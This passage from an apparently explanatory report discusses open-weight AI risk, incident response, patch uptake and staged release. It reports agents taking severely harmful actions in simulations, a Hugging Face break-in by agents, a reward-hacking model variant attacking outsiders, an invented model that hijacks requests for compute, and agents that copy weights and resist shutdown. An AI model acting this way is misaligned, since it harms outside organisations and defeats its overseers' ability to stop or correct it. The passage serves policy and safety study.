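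Corrections might not reach an offline model either. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the setting was fake. But the difference suggests that an owner who keeps Mythos 5 on an offline machine could miss a considerable reduction in risk.

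### Whether open weights make loss of control more likely

The developer can't see what the ship's agent does, but the agent can't reach the outside world. Someone else could run the same downloaded model on a machine with an internet connection and access to a bank account. Researchers disagree about whether this increases the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can regain control of it.

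Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave loss of control out of the risks they identify. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. Their framework still includes red lines for loss of control from an earlier framework, and a developer whose model crosses one is supposed to suspend its release. They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

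*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats open weights mainly as a misuse problem, and discusses loss of control in connection with developers who use AI to automate their own safety work and oversight. One reason for this division is that the leading laboratories have the most capable models, so they should encounter dangerous behaviour first and be able to warn others. Well-supervised models could also help defend against unsupervised ones. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing hardware, which limits who can run them and would make it harder for an escaped agent to keep itself running.

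Critics reply that this leaves no plan for open models. Research on AI control mostly assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take basic precautions, but anyone can run a downloaded model without them. A laboratory that sees a warning sign may not publish it, and there is no agreed standard for which signs should halt a release. Even if most developers held back, a single developer could undo their restraint by releasing a comparable model. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. It took about seven months to find the January incident, which is longer than some estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, so a warning could come after a comparable open model is already public.

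*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that developers should not release the most capable class of models as open weights, because others could then build the model into an autonomous agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. A provider can stop a hosted agent, even one that has escaped from its test environment, by refusing its next request, since the agent needs the provider's servers for every step. But no single company can cut off an agent that can copy downloaded weights to another machine.

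The lack of evidence that Tse and colleagues cite supports their position less than it first appears to. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and learned of them only because Anthropic had transcripts to search. If someone had run the same agents from downloaded weights, those organisations might still not know. Some of the activity would still have been detected, since PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. But hosted models will tend to dominate any list of incidents simply because their providers keep records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI would lead to loss of control, however the models are released.

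Laboratory tests could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model in the ways its users commonly do, and compare how often it oversteps its limits before and after. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a version of its own Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. So further training can produce an agent that attacks outsiders even when nobody has trained it to do so. But Anthropic chose the flawed tasks on purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would cause the same problem. If common kinds of fine-tuning had little effect, that would favour Tse and colleagues.

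Only the people who run open-weight agents could supply evidence from real use. To let researchers compare these agents with hosted ones, they would need to share how many attempts their agents made, how many the local limits blocked and how often the agents gave up, but many of them chose local models to avoid sharing such records. Researchers could also test whether an agent can obtain hardware, copy its weights there and keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. One confirmed case outside the laboratory would be strong evidence that open release removes a means of stopping an agent. If agents repeatedly failed to do this in realistic tests, the results would be reassuring, but only for models about as capable as those tested.

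## Incident response: finding a fault, fixing it and reporting it

Some misuse gets past filters, and some agents overstep their limits despite supervision, so developers also plan for incident response. This means finding a fault in a deployed model, limiting the harm, correcting the fault and learning from it. Whoever controls a running copy of a model can do most of this work, but when others download a model, its developer usually controls only its own copy.

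### The response cycle

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted incident response from computer security to the most capable AI models. They expected testing to miss some dangers and others to appear only after release, for example when users make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools. They asked developers to prepare a range of corrections, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts per hour, removing a feature, forbidding high-stakes uses or shutting the model down.

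The milder corrections are useful because shutting down a model can do harm, for instance to an emergency service that depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. They recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers beforehand and keep a contractual right to restrict the model.

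One of their invented scenarios shows how quickly a prepared company could act. At one in the morning, a hosted model starts giving replies unrelated to the prompts. Customers mark these replies as unsatisfactory, and when the share passes 3%, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. Staff compare the odd replies with what those users say they asked for, and conclude by five o'clock that someone is tampering with requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan lets the team leader shut the model down without further permission. Staff later find that the model itself was hijacking requests to get more computing power.

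This fault is easy to spot, because the replies are obvious nonsense and customers have a button for reporting them. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice would take longer to catch. Even in the easy case, the response depends on every request passing through the company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there, and they call control over access a "prerequisite" for their other recommendations.

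The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers a similar cycle in more technical detail. The coalition, an industry group, wrote the framework for security teams at any organisation that runs AI systems, including those that did not develop the model. The table follows the framework's five phases and adds the powers each one needs.

| Phase | Typical work | Power needed | Developer of an open-weight model | Organisation running a copy |
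|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List the models in use, decide who may switch them off, rehearse | None yet, but the plan has to match the powers available later | Can prepare warnings and a way to publish fixes | Can do all of it |
| Detection and analysis | Notice the fault, find what triggers it and whom it affects | Live monitoring or logging | Relies on outside reports and laboratory tests | Can do it for its own users |
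| Containment | Add emergency filters, block users, disable tools, go back to an older version | Live monitoring, updating and withdrawal | Can only advise | Can do all of it |
| Correction and recovery | Remove the cause, test the repair, restore service | Updating | Can publish a corrected version | Can install that version or make its own repair |
| Review | Reconstruct events and change the plan | Logging | Needs records from whoever ran the model | Can do it if it kept records |

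A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can therefore find, fix and report a fault without the developer. But this protects only the bank. Other companies using the same model learn nothing from the bank's investigation unless the bank shares it, and a fraudster with a copy would not want to investigate.

The Coalition for Secure AI asks organisations to log each prompt and reply, the model version, the tools the model called and an identifier that links the steps of a session. Investigators need the exact reply because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. They should also copy the evidence, including the model's weights, before containing the incident, because containment can destroy evidence.

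The bank is better placed here than a hosted service's customer, because it has the file that caused the problem. Providers of hosted models often change which model a name refers to. *Silent Updates* (2026), which examines how nine providers document their models, reports that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of systems over nineteen months. Google offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version. This central control lets a provider fix faults quickly, but a customer who reports a fault a month later may no longer be able to reproduce it. The provider can still reproduce the fault if it kept the old version and recorded which version produced the response.

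Logs can also lack what investigators need. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that standard security monitoring misses unusual patterns in a model's output and unexpected behaviour after an update, and that privacy settings further limit what is recorded.

So far, little evidence supports incident response plans for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing approaches to incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for exercises that simulate events such as model theft, plans that organisations have tested in operation, and tools that return a system to a version known to be safe. Such tools help only where someone can access the system.

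An agent can also handle part of the response itself. *AIR* (2026) builds into the agent checks that detect an incident, steps that contain it and undo its effects, and a final step meant to stop it happening again. An agent on an offline ship could use these without contacting anyone. But other agents would not get the correction until somebody passed it on, and the owner could remove the mechanism.

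### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected excessive flattery in GPT-4o by restoring an earlier version. Updating and withdrawal worked better than monitoring in this case. Although OpenAI had every means of monitoring the model, Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with identifying the fault. Outsiders could have found the same fault in an open-weight model, perhaps sooner, because they could have studied the weights as well as the replies.

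If they had found it in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and a warning, and asked hosting platforms to remove the old one. It could not have changed the copies people already had. Casper and colleagues report 3 million downloads a month, and at that rate a fault that took a month to find would already have gone out in about 3 million downloads. Later downloaders would get the correction automatically, but earlier ones would have to hear about it and choose to install it.

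People also build new models by training open-weight models further, and the new models inherit the original's flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Correcting the original does not repair them. Someone who has trained gpt-oss-120b on legal documents would have to repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result, or find another way to repair the model they have.

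*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes an adapter that patches models whose refusals have weakened during further training. An organisation can add it without retraining the model, then decide whether to release the patched model or hold it back. The evaluation used fixed test prompts sent through an ordinary chat or tool interface. It did not cover jailbreaks optimised against the patched model, or attackers who have the weights. The patch also helps only if an organisation chooses to apply it.

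Company policies do not always distinguish hosted models from downloaded ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models. NVIDIA's responses to misuse include returning a model to a previous version and ending its availability. Neither response affects copies that people have already downloaded. The framework also provides for warning other developers through NVIDIA's security bulletin, which can work for downloaded models if the people running them read it and act on it.

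### How many copies get the fix

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, measured how often people update the software that serves downloaded models. Ollama is a popular program for running them on one's own computer. It has no built-in password check, and some common ways of installing it leave it open to the whole internet. From February 2025 to February 2026, the researchers scanned all public IPv4 internet addresses once a day and queried each Ollama server that answered for its version and models. They found Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, 16,059 of which were active on the last day.

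They then picked five known security flaws and looked at the addresses running a version too old to contain the fix. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the servers at those addresses upgraded while keeping the same address. The mix of versions on the internet did improve, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

These percentages probably understate how many owners update. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so the researchers had little time to see an upgrade. If an owner upgraded a server and it came back at a different address, the researchers would count one departure and one arrival. The sample also leaves out careful owners who keep their servers off the public internet. Still, many owners had time to update and did not, since about a tenth of the addresses were visible on at least 90 days and a typical version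 stayed in use for 114 days.

The study covers the program that runs the models, not the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about whether owners would install corrected models. They may do so less readily than they update the program, because they have less reason to. A security flaw in Ollama exposes the server's owner to attack, whereas a fault that makes a model more helpful to criminals harms other people.

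*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces 16,977 models with security vulnerabilities and finds about 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 software repositories. Security advisories were available, but developers often loaded the models without checking where a file came from or whether anyone had altered it, and some switched off their software's safeguards. The references do not prove that anyone still runs the models, but they show that many links to the faulty versions remain after a public warning, and each new user of that code may download the model again.

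Makers of phones, vehicles and other devices can usually send updates directly, so the delay depends on how often a device connects and whether its owner can refuse the update.

### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how these delays add up. Suppose that a fault causes harmful events at a steady rate across all copies of a model, and that each copy stops causing them once it receives the fix. Then:

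expected events = daily rate × (days to detect + days to fix + average days until copies update)

In an example with invented figures, a fault causes 0.1 events a day, or one every ten days. The provider of a hosted system detects the fault in 3 days, fixes it in 2 days and updates every user at once, so the expected number of events is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 0) = 0.5. The maker of a fleet of devices takes 30 days to detect the same fault because it relies on complaints. It also writes the fix in 2 days, but the devices take 60 days on average to install it. The expected number of events is then 0.1 × (30 + 2 + 60) = 9.2, about 18 times as many.

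The difference in detection time is plausible even if both companies are equally diligent. At this rate, the first harmful event comes after ten days on average, and the device maker will have about three to investigate by day 30. The hosted provider can search its logs for faulty replies that hurt nobody, which may be far more common, so it does not have to wait for harm. It can also block the faulty replies on the day it finds them, before it has a proper fix, which would reduce its total from 0.5 to 0.3.

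Now suppose that 40% of the devices never update during the 730 days after the faulty version came out, while the other 60% still take 60 days on average. The devices that update run the faulty version for an average of 92 days and the rest for all 730, so the total is 0.1 × (0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 730), or about 35 events. The devices that never update account for 29 of them.

Faster detection helps very little at that point. If the maker found the fault in 15 days instead of 30, the total would fall by less than one event. If it persuaded half of the holdouts to update at the same pace as everyone else, the total would fall to 22. With downloaded weights, nearly everyone could be a holdout. If only 2.9% of copies updated, the highest share that Xu and colleagues observed, the fix would reduce the total from 73 events to 71. This estimate is too pessimistic to the extent that people stop using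 old models for other reasons, as many Ollama servers vanished within days. A retired copy does no more harm, so a realistic estimate would count the days until each copy is updated or retired.

The formula also treats all copies as equally dangerous, which is reasonable for accidents but not for misuse, because people who exploit a fault have a reason not to update. If the 40% who never update caused 80% of the events, the total would be about 60. The rate could also rise, because attackers may learn from the announcement of a fix what to look for in unpatched copies.

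### Containment without an off switch

For some faults, waiting months for a fix would be unacceptable. If an AI agent is copying itself between machines and resisting attempts to stop it, nobody can rely on the owners of those machines to install an update. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes acting on the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the system needs to run.

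He separates accidents from deliberate resistance. An accident might involve trading agents that compete for resources faster than people can follow. He suggests handling accidents with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which operators can install beforehand and reset quickly. If an AI system works to evade control, he proposes that the authorities escalate as needed, from monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, to shutting down networks and denying computing power, and finally to cutting electricity. They would also have to eliminate the threat before restoring service, because dormant copies could start up again.

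The disruption rises steeply along this scale. A provider that withdraws a hosted model inconveniences its customers, while a government that cuts the power puts people on life support at risk. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this risk and therefore wants societies to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for such a shutdown. His proposal does not cover detection, although someone would have to detect the incident before choosing any of these measures. Without records from the machines involved, officials might have to decide on a very disruptive shutdown with little evidence of what they were dealing with. In their risk framework for open weights, Tse and colleagues write that if a developer finds after release that a model crosses a red line, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem because nobody can reverse the release.

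### Legal duties to log, monitor and report

Laws in the European Union and California now require parts of this cycle. They differ in who they apply to and how much a provider must know about its model's use.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Start date | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, with some duties for the organisations using it | In the original Act, 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
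| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it, as a way to show that they comply with the Act | Published in July 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

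The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a provider should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original dates.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, whether the system is an offline medical device or a cloud service. The provider and the organisation using the system each have to keep only the logs they control, for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider that cannot observe its system in use can get this data from its customers, who must inform it of any serious incident they discover. In practice, such a provider needs contracts and a reporting channel that work without a live connection.

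The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrections, but it does not require providers of general-purpose models to log every conversation. Tse and colleagues note that publishing the weights does not remove the duty to track and report. The provider of an open-weight model cannot track incidents that leave no trace outside the user's machine. The Code of Practice allows for this by asking signatories to also look at outside sources, such as police and press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems. Signatories also have to keep the documents for at least five years, a requirement that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes in its survey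 of company practice.

Outside sources work best for harms that people connect with a particular model, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Victims of fraud can rarely make that connection, so the provider of an open-weight model can comply fully with the Code and still learn little about deliberate misuse.

Responsibility can also pass to a company that modifies a model. According to Tse and colleagues, a company also becomes a provider under the EU rules if it changes a general-purpose model enough to significantly alter its abilities or systemic risk. If that company hosts the altered model, it may have the logs that the original developer lacks. But the rule is of little use against an anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

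SB 53 sets a narrower test for what developers have to report. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring. The theft of a model's weights counts if it results in death or injury, so a developer would have to find out what the thieves did with the model to know whether the theft was reportable. The law does not require developers to keep logs of users' conversations, but the state's Office of Emergency Services must take reports from the public, which could bring in cases that a developer cannot see.

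In both the EU and California, the fixed deadlines for reporting an incident start when the provider learns of it. A company that monitors its model closely will therefore have more incidents to report and more deadlines to meet than one that doesn't, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. The EU's monitoring duties partly offset this incentive. SB 53 offsets it less, although it requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents.

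Reporting an incident also does not by itself stop it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns governments not to assume that requiring reports creates the capacity to respond. It adds that deadlines can make reports unreliable if they fall before the company has found the root cause. A developer without logs may not find the cause within 15 days, or at all. If a developer reports a fault in open weights, the authority can pass on a warning, but neither can correct the copies already downloaded.

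The Frontier Model Forum also runs a voluntary channel through which companies can warn each other before a problem reaches the threshold for a formal report. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum says this has already improved security at member companies. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include any Chinese developers, which have become especially important providers of open-weight models. Unless the forum extends the channel to these developers, they will not receive warnings through it about flaws common to many models.

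## Releasing a model in stages

Once a developer has distributed copies of a model, it can correct few of them, so a cautious developer releases the model in stages. It gives a small group access, observes what happens, and decides whether to widen, keep or withdraw access. If it widens access, it observes the larger group and decides again.

Releasing a model in stages lets the developer learn about it, since real users find faults that testers miss. It also gives defenders time, for instance so that software companies can repair security flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. To learn from a stage, the developer has to monitor or log what the early users do, but defenders can use a head start even without this monitoring. Both purposes require that the developer can still stop the release, which is impossible once the weights are public.

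OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early text generator. It published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't monitor how people used it or take it back. It could only decide whether to publish the next size. In May it also published sample texts from all four sizes, so researchers could work on detecting the full model's output six months before anyone could download it. Developers now mostly use stages to expand access to hosted models, which lets them monitor use and restrict access again.

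### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, mainly to give defenders time. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws.

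In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic released Fable 5, with its filters, to the public. In October, it moved Project Glasswing's members into a verification programme with three levels of access. Other security teams can also apply to the programme.

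Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Vetted organisations get Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards. Anthropic can offer both versions because users never receive the weights. If they did, anyone with Fable could try to remove the extra safeguards.

Anthropic's 30-day logs cover Mythos users by default, and the company could also reverse a stage of the release. It suspended Mythos 5 under the export-control order in June, then restored access for some US organisations once the government approved. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US restrictions. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so no order could recall it.

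It is less clear how Anthropic decided that a model of this class was ready for the public. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June it said it was still developing them. Outsiders could read about the launch tests when Fable 5 came out later in June, but neither announcement had given a test result that the safeguards had to reach.

The evidence is mixed on whether defenders used their head start well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530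 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some fixes, but it also conceded that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its figures. The number had risen only modestly by November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the list but only 15 fixes.

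Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the project look worse than it was. By May, Anthropic had passed on fewer than a tenth as many serious flaws as the model had flagged, because people had to check them first, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The list also covers only open-source software, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out, so it leaves out any repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Still, 15 fixes in about two months is very few. The head start seems to have helped organisations that could repair their own code much more than it helped projects that depend on volunteers.

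### GLM-5.3

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It opened the model to subscribers on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" during training. The card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
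|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks that use flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within a six-hour budget, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's own figures, and noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai does not list Fable 5 among the models that Z.ai itself ran on ExploitGym. If the CyberGym scores are a fair guide, Glasswing's first partners had less than five months before anyone could download a model about as good as Anthropic's at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's model at exploiting flaws, so the partners had longer to prepare for a downloadable model that matched it in that skill.

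Accounts of the stages differ slightly. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, write that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then access broadened, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers could already use the model on the day Z.ai announced it. The partners must have started before the announcement or tested the model while subscribers were using it. The two-week wait for the weights delayed only unmonitored use. An attacker with a subscription could try the model immediately, although Z.ai could see the requests and close the account.

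Z.ai also reported finding more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SiliconANGLE reports that about half were of medium severity or higher, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts more than 1,000 in the two most serious categories and credits Z.ai's GLM models in general. The model card has no count of vulnerabilities, so the figures come from Z.ai's announcement and its disclosure site.

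Two weeks is a short time to repair so many flaws. According to Anthropic, maintainers take two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, and users then have to install the patch. The software industry usually waits 90 days before making a flaw public. Z.ai may have reported many of its findings before August, which would have given maintainers more time.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), or on 25 August according to noze. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved, and the model card contains no results from the safety review. Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before the review was over. It could presumably have postponed the release again if the review had gone badly, but it never said publicly what would have made it do so.

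The licence lets almost anyone use, alter and sell the model. However, companies that offer others access to run or train models must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This lets Z.ai decide after release whether some companies that could monitor a great many users may use the model commercially. But it does nothing about a criminal with a private copy, and Z.ai has acknowledged that it cannot control how people use or modify the published model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes without the condition and had nearly five times as many downloads by 2 September, noze found.

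Whether two weeks was too short also depends on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking ability would speed up the threat considerably. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts his warning with US and UK government institutes' tests of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not manage the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, without their safeguards, managed it on an average of 20. Those results are reassuring about Kimi K3, but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark to Kimi K3's 32.2%.

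### A plan with more stages

In July 2026, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, proposed a longer path to publication for models more capable than Inkling and Inkling-Small, the two open-weight models the company had just released. Tests, including fine-tuning tests, had suggested that those two added no material risk beyond that of models already available to download.

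| Stage | Who gets access | What it is for | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use of the hosted model | Selected defenders | Finding and patching weaknesses | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and what the model can do at most | Yes, if no copy leaves the developer's control |
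| Monitored public use | Anyone | Seeing patterns of misuse before controls come off | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone | Letting people run and alter the model themselves | No |

With hosted fine-tuning, people train the model further on the developer's servers, so the developer can see what they are training it to do and can revoke their access. This is closer to open release than ordinary hosted use is. A developer that never lets outsiders train the model will learn little about what they would train it to do.

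Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports each time, rather than follow a fixed sequence of stages that has to end in publication. A model it holds back now might become safe to publish later as defences improve. It admits it does not yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how uncertainty should affect the decision. It has also not settled which changes in a model should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

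Without answers to these questions, developers can't yet use the plan to decide what to do. Two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Like the plan, the paper would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, and it looks to government AI safety institutes to develop shared risk thresholds and test methods.

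### What a clean trial period proves

Part of the difficulty in deciding when to advance is statistical. Suppose that a developer monitors 10,000 independent sessions and finds no serious misuse. If *p* is the chance of serious misuse in any one session, then the chance of seeing none at all is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Over 3 million later sessions, that rate would still produce

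3,000,000 × 0.0003 = 900 cases.

The true number of cases of misuse might be zero, but the trial can't rule out 900. Three million sessions is a realistic figure, since a popular open-weight model can be downloaded that many times in a month. To lower the limit to a single case, the developer would need about 9 million sessions without misuse, three times the later use it wants to predict.

Real trials provide weaker evidence than this one. If the monitor recognises only half of all serious misuse, the limit doubles to about 1,800 cases. Sessions are also rarely independent, because many come from the same user. If the 10,000 sessions came from 50 organisations, roughly the number in Glasswing's first group, the developer would have a sample of 50, not 10,000. Even if those organisations were chosen at random and none misused the model, up to about 6% of similar organisations could be willing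 to do so.

A trial of this size is much better at finding common faults. If a model gave dangerous advice in one session in 1,000, the developer should expect about ten cases in 10,000 sessions, with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing none. Staging is therefore better for catching accidents that affect ordinary users than for estimating rare, deliberate misuse.

All of these calculations assume that later users resemble the monitored ones, which is probably untrue for misuse. Early users of a restricted model have passed some kind of check and know that the developer can identify them, so someone planning a crime has good reason to wait until the weights are released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that the set of people able to misuse a model also depends on practical matters such as what hardware it needs and how easy its interface is to use. These can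 change long after the trial. The full GLM-5.3, for example, takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, but within days of its release other developers had compressed it to as little as 217.

The model can change too, because people who have the weights can remove its safeguards. A trial with those safeguards in place measures only how people use the protected model. Özcan and colleagues therefore warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

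### When each model is only slightly better

If a new model is only slightly more capable than one people can already download, staging may not be worth the trouble. Attackers can use the older model in the meantime, so defenders gain almost no time. A developer with thorough tests and good filters may also learn little from a restricted trial.

The delay can harm defenders who are not on the list. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped the leading US models from helping. A security team in that position needs a capable model quickly and may not have time to apply for a verification programme.

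These are good reasons to keep the stages short for a model that is a small advance, but developers do not always know beforehand how large an advance will be. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, and the company says the speed of the gain surprised it. A similar surprise in a hosted model would be easier to deal with, because the provider could restrict the model again.

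Tse and colleagues warn that successive releases can each look acceptable but together increase risk substantially. If each of ten new models were 10% more dangerous than its predecessor, for instance, the last would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model released before them. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see more than a 10% increase. The developer therefore also needs to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the last model for which defenders were known to be prepared.

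Developers cannot reverse the last step, releasing the weights, so moving from a hosted model to open weights needs stronger evidence than moving from 50 hosted users to 200, where they can still undo a mistake. Releasing the weights can still be reasonable if an equally capable model is already public, because withholding another one then achieves little.

### Staging a model that will run offline

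A developer who intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first. The developer can then correct faults that show up in ordinary use before anyone has a copy of the weights, and every later user gets the corrections without installing anything. If the GPT-4o flattery fault had appeared in an open-weight model during a hosted trial, the developer could have corrected it for everyone before release. The developer can also offer hosted fine-tuning during the trial to see whether common kinds of further training weaken the model's safeguards.

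The developer could make the delay last until maintainers have fixed a certain share of the serious security flaws that the model has found, and announce that share before the trial begins. Judging by the Glasswing figures, this could take many months for open-source software. By then, another developer may have published a comparable model, in which case further delay would help defenders little.

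Makers of phones, vehicles and sensors can release a new model to some of their devices first. For example, they can install it on a hundred delivery robots, study the records and then install it on the rest. The trial has to last longer than the gap between connections. If a sensor uploads its records once a month, a two-week trial may end before the maker has received any. A customer with an air-gapped system can start at a single site, but the developer will learn only what that customer agrees to share.

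## Risk thresholds and safety cases

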